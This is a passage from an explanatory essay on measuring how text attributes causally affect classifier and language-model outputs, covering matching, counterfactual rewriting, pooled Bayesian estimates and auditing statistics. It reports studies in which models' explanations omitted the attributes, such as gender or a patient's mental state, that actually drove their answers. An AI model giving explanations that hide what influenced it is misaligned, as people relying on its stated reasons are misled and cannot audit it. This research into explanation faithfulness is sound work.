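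Matching has a less obvious problem, because it compares f's output on one person's text with an average over other people's. Suppose good service adds exactly 0.2 to f's output on every review, while the author's style adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal probability. Averaging over many matches cancels the influence of their styles, but the original author's style still affects the estimate. The estimated effect of adding good service is therefore about 0.3 for reviews whose style lowers the score and 0.1 for those whose style raises it. The average of these estimates is correct, but they make a constant effect appear to vary from review to review.

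Even the individual effect, as Abraham and colleagues define it, involves an average. It is the average score of all the reviews the diner might have written after the changed visit, minus the score of the one review the diner did write. Suppose the reviews the diner could have written about the actual visit would score 0.4 on average, but the wording the diner chose scored 0.5. If the average after the changed visit is 0.7, the individual effect is 0.2, although the change in the visit raises the expected score by 0.3. The 0.2 is the right figure for explaining this review's score, while the 0.3 describes the effect on this diner's reviews in general.

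For benchmarks with random text generation, Toker and colleagues suggest producing several counterfactuals for each original and averaging over them. This averaging is unnecessary in LIBERTy because each change leads to exactly one counterfactual text.

### Sharing information between questions

*Walk the Talk?* examines whether language models' explanations mention the attributes that influenced their answers. Each explanation is about one question, so the researchers estimate the effects for each question. Estimating effects one text at a time requires a lot of data when a model's answers vary from run to run, so they combine information from different questions to reduce the amount needed.

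In one paper's introductory example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job. It chose candidate B, a woman, in 74 of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose candidate A, now the woman, in 70 of 100 runs. Its explanations cited skills, personality and age but never gender.

The swap raised candidate A's chances from 26% to 70%. If the question had started with the woman as candidate A, the same swap would have lowered them from 70% to 26%, and the average over both versions would be zero. Only the size of the effect is comparable between such questions, and the method therefore pools sizes but not directions. It works as follows:

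1. Collect 50 answers to each question and to each edited version, in which GPT-4o has replaced or removed one attribute.
2. Use logistic regression to model how far each edit shifts the log-odds of each answer. Call this shift β.
3. Assume that the shifts for all attributes in a category, such as identity, come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and an unknown standard deviation σ. Estimate σ and all the shifts together.
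4. Convert the shifts back into answer probabilities and measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart.

If σ is small, a large estimated shift in one question is probably noise, so the model shrinks it toward 0. It multiplies the estimate by approximately σ² / (σ² + s²), where s is the estimate's standard error. An estimated shift of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.5 becomes 0.2 if σ is 0.25, but 0.8 if σ is 1. Because the distribution has mean 0, shifts of +1 and −1 don't cancel, and both are evidence that σ is large.

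Pooling only helps if the attributes in a category have effects of similar size. GPT-4o sorted the attributes of the social bias questions into 40 categories, which the researchers merged into identity, behaviour and context. Race, gender, wealth and disability therefore share one σ. If race affected a model's answers and the other three did not, the method would underestimate the effect of race, though 50 answers per version should limit the error.

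The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since replaced, on 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The bias questions describe two people, add weak evidence and ask, for example, which of them is incompetent. The table gives the effect of an identity attribute in five of these questions.

| Question | Attribute | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
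|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who was trying to buy drugs? | race and gender | 0.06 | 1.24 | 0.02 |
| Who is generally incompetent? | wealth | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Who was acting calmly? | gender | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Who is productive? | disability | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Who stayed in the car? | names | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The researchers picked these questions as illustrations, so the range may not be typical. Still, no single average would describe GPT-4o's response to identity in both the first and the last question. The direction of the effect also varies. GPT-3.5 was more likely to pick a person as the drug buyer when they were described as a Black man instead of a white woman, which fits a stereotype, but it was also more likely to call a person productive when they used a wheelchair, which goes against one.

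Each figure in the table is an average over edits, so it can combine different kinds of behaviour. In the drugs question, GPT-4o usually declined to choose, and picked the person asking about prices in only 8% of runs. When the edit removed race and gender, that rate rose to 95%, which suggests that mentioning social identity had triggered a safety measure. When the edit instead swapped the two identities, the rate more than tripled from 8%, which is a social bias. The effect of 1.24 doesn't distinguish the safety measure from the bias.

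To score the explanations, the researchers correlated the attributes' effects with how often the explanations mentioned them, again pooling information between questions. On the bias questions, the average correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On the medical questions, it was 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. In a medical question about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

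These averages also hide the results for one subgroup. Five of the 30 bias questions, such as who stayed in the car, had a clear answer in the text, and all three models scored 0.95 on them.

Scores for single questions are still imprecise after pooling. On the question about incompetence, GPT-4o's correlation was −0.34, with a 90% interval from −0.92 to 0.28. Its average over all 30 questions had a narrower interval, from 0.24 to 0.86, but that was still too wide to show that the three models differ.

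### Ranking attributes for a text and for a dataset

If averages are easier to estimate than individual effects, estimators should do better on whole datasets than on single texts. LIBERTy's results seem to confirm this. The table gives order-faithfulness, where higher is better and guessing scores about 0.5.

| Method | Single texts | Whole datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned to the label | 0.74 | 0.85 |
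| Matching, similar predicted attributes | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Matching, same labels | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Matching, off-the-shelf embedding | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.49 | 0.61 |

But the two columns rank different things, as Toker and colleagues point out in a footnote. For a single text, they compare two attribute changes class by class, including the signs. For a whole dataset, they compare attributes, such as education and gender. To score each attribute's importance, they average the effect of each change over the texts, add up the absolute values for all classes, and average the totals over the attribute's changes.

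Averaging out random errors probably explains some of the improvement. The second task is also easier in one respect, because it ignores the direction of an effect. An estimator that got every effect's size right and its sign wrong would score 1 on whole datasets and close to 0 on single texts. The increase from 0.49 to 0.61 therefore doesn't show that rewriting is reliable for average effects in the sense a regulator needs.

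The importance score also averages over texts before taking absolute values, so gender would have an importance of 0 in the opening example. Toker and colleagues' measure of how strongly a classifier responds to an attribute takes absolute values before averaging, so it would detect the effect.

Errors in the ranking can matter even when the overall score is good. For GPT-4o's predictions on the CVs, the three most important attributes were work experience, education and race. The best matching method put age in the top three instead of race, and rewriting put socioeconomic status there instead. An auditor who investigated only the top three attributes would have missed race with either method.

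### When an average is enough

An average effect predicts single cases well if the attribute's contribution doesn't depend on the rest of the text, as with service in the restaurant example. Few classifiers are exactly additive, but the average is still useful if the individual effects are close to it. For an average effect m with standard deviation s, the share of texts with no effect or an effect in the opposite direction is at most

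s² / (s² + m²).

If the average effect is 0.2 and individual effects have a standard deviation of 0.05, at most 6% of them can be zero or negative, by Cantelli's inequality. With a standard deviation of 0.2, up to 50% can be, so the average can be a poor guide even to the direction of a single effect.

An attribute can change every score by the same amount but change only some decisions. If it adds 0.1 to every score and the classifier accepts CVs that score at least 0.5, it changes the decision only for CVs that would otherwise score between 0.4 and 0.5. Because the attribute never lowers a score, the difference between the acceptance rates with and without it equals the share of CVs for which it changes the decision.

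To show whether an average applies to single cases, an auditor with pairs of texts can report

- the signed average effect, with its confidence interval
- the mean absolute effect and the standard deviation
- the range that contains the middle 90% of the individual effects
- the number of decisions that changed in each direction.

The confidence interval can't replace the other figures because it only shows how precisely the average is estimated. With 10,000 CVs in the opening example, the standard error of the average is 0.003, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.006 to 0.006. That is a very precise estimate of zero, even though every individual effect has a size of 0.3. More CVs would narrow the interval without changing the spread of the individual effects.

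The measured spread also includes noise from rewriting. Paraphrases that keep the gender, like those Yang and colleagues used as a baseline, can help estimate that noise. Suppose the measured effects have a standard deviation of 0.13, and paraphrasing alone changes scores with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the noise is independent of the true effects and the paraphrases are about as noisy as the gender edits, the true effects have a standard deviation of √(0.13² − 0.05²) = 0.12. In that case, most of the spread reflects real differences between CVs in how gender affects the classifier's score.
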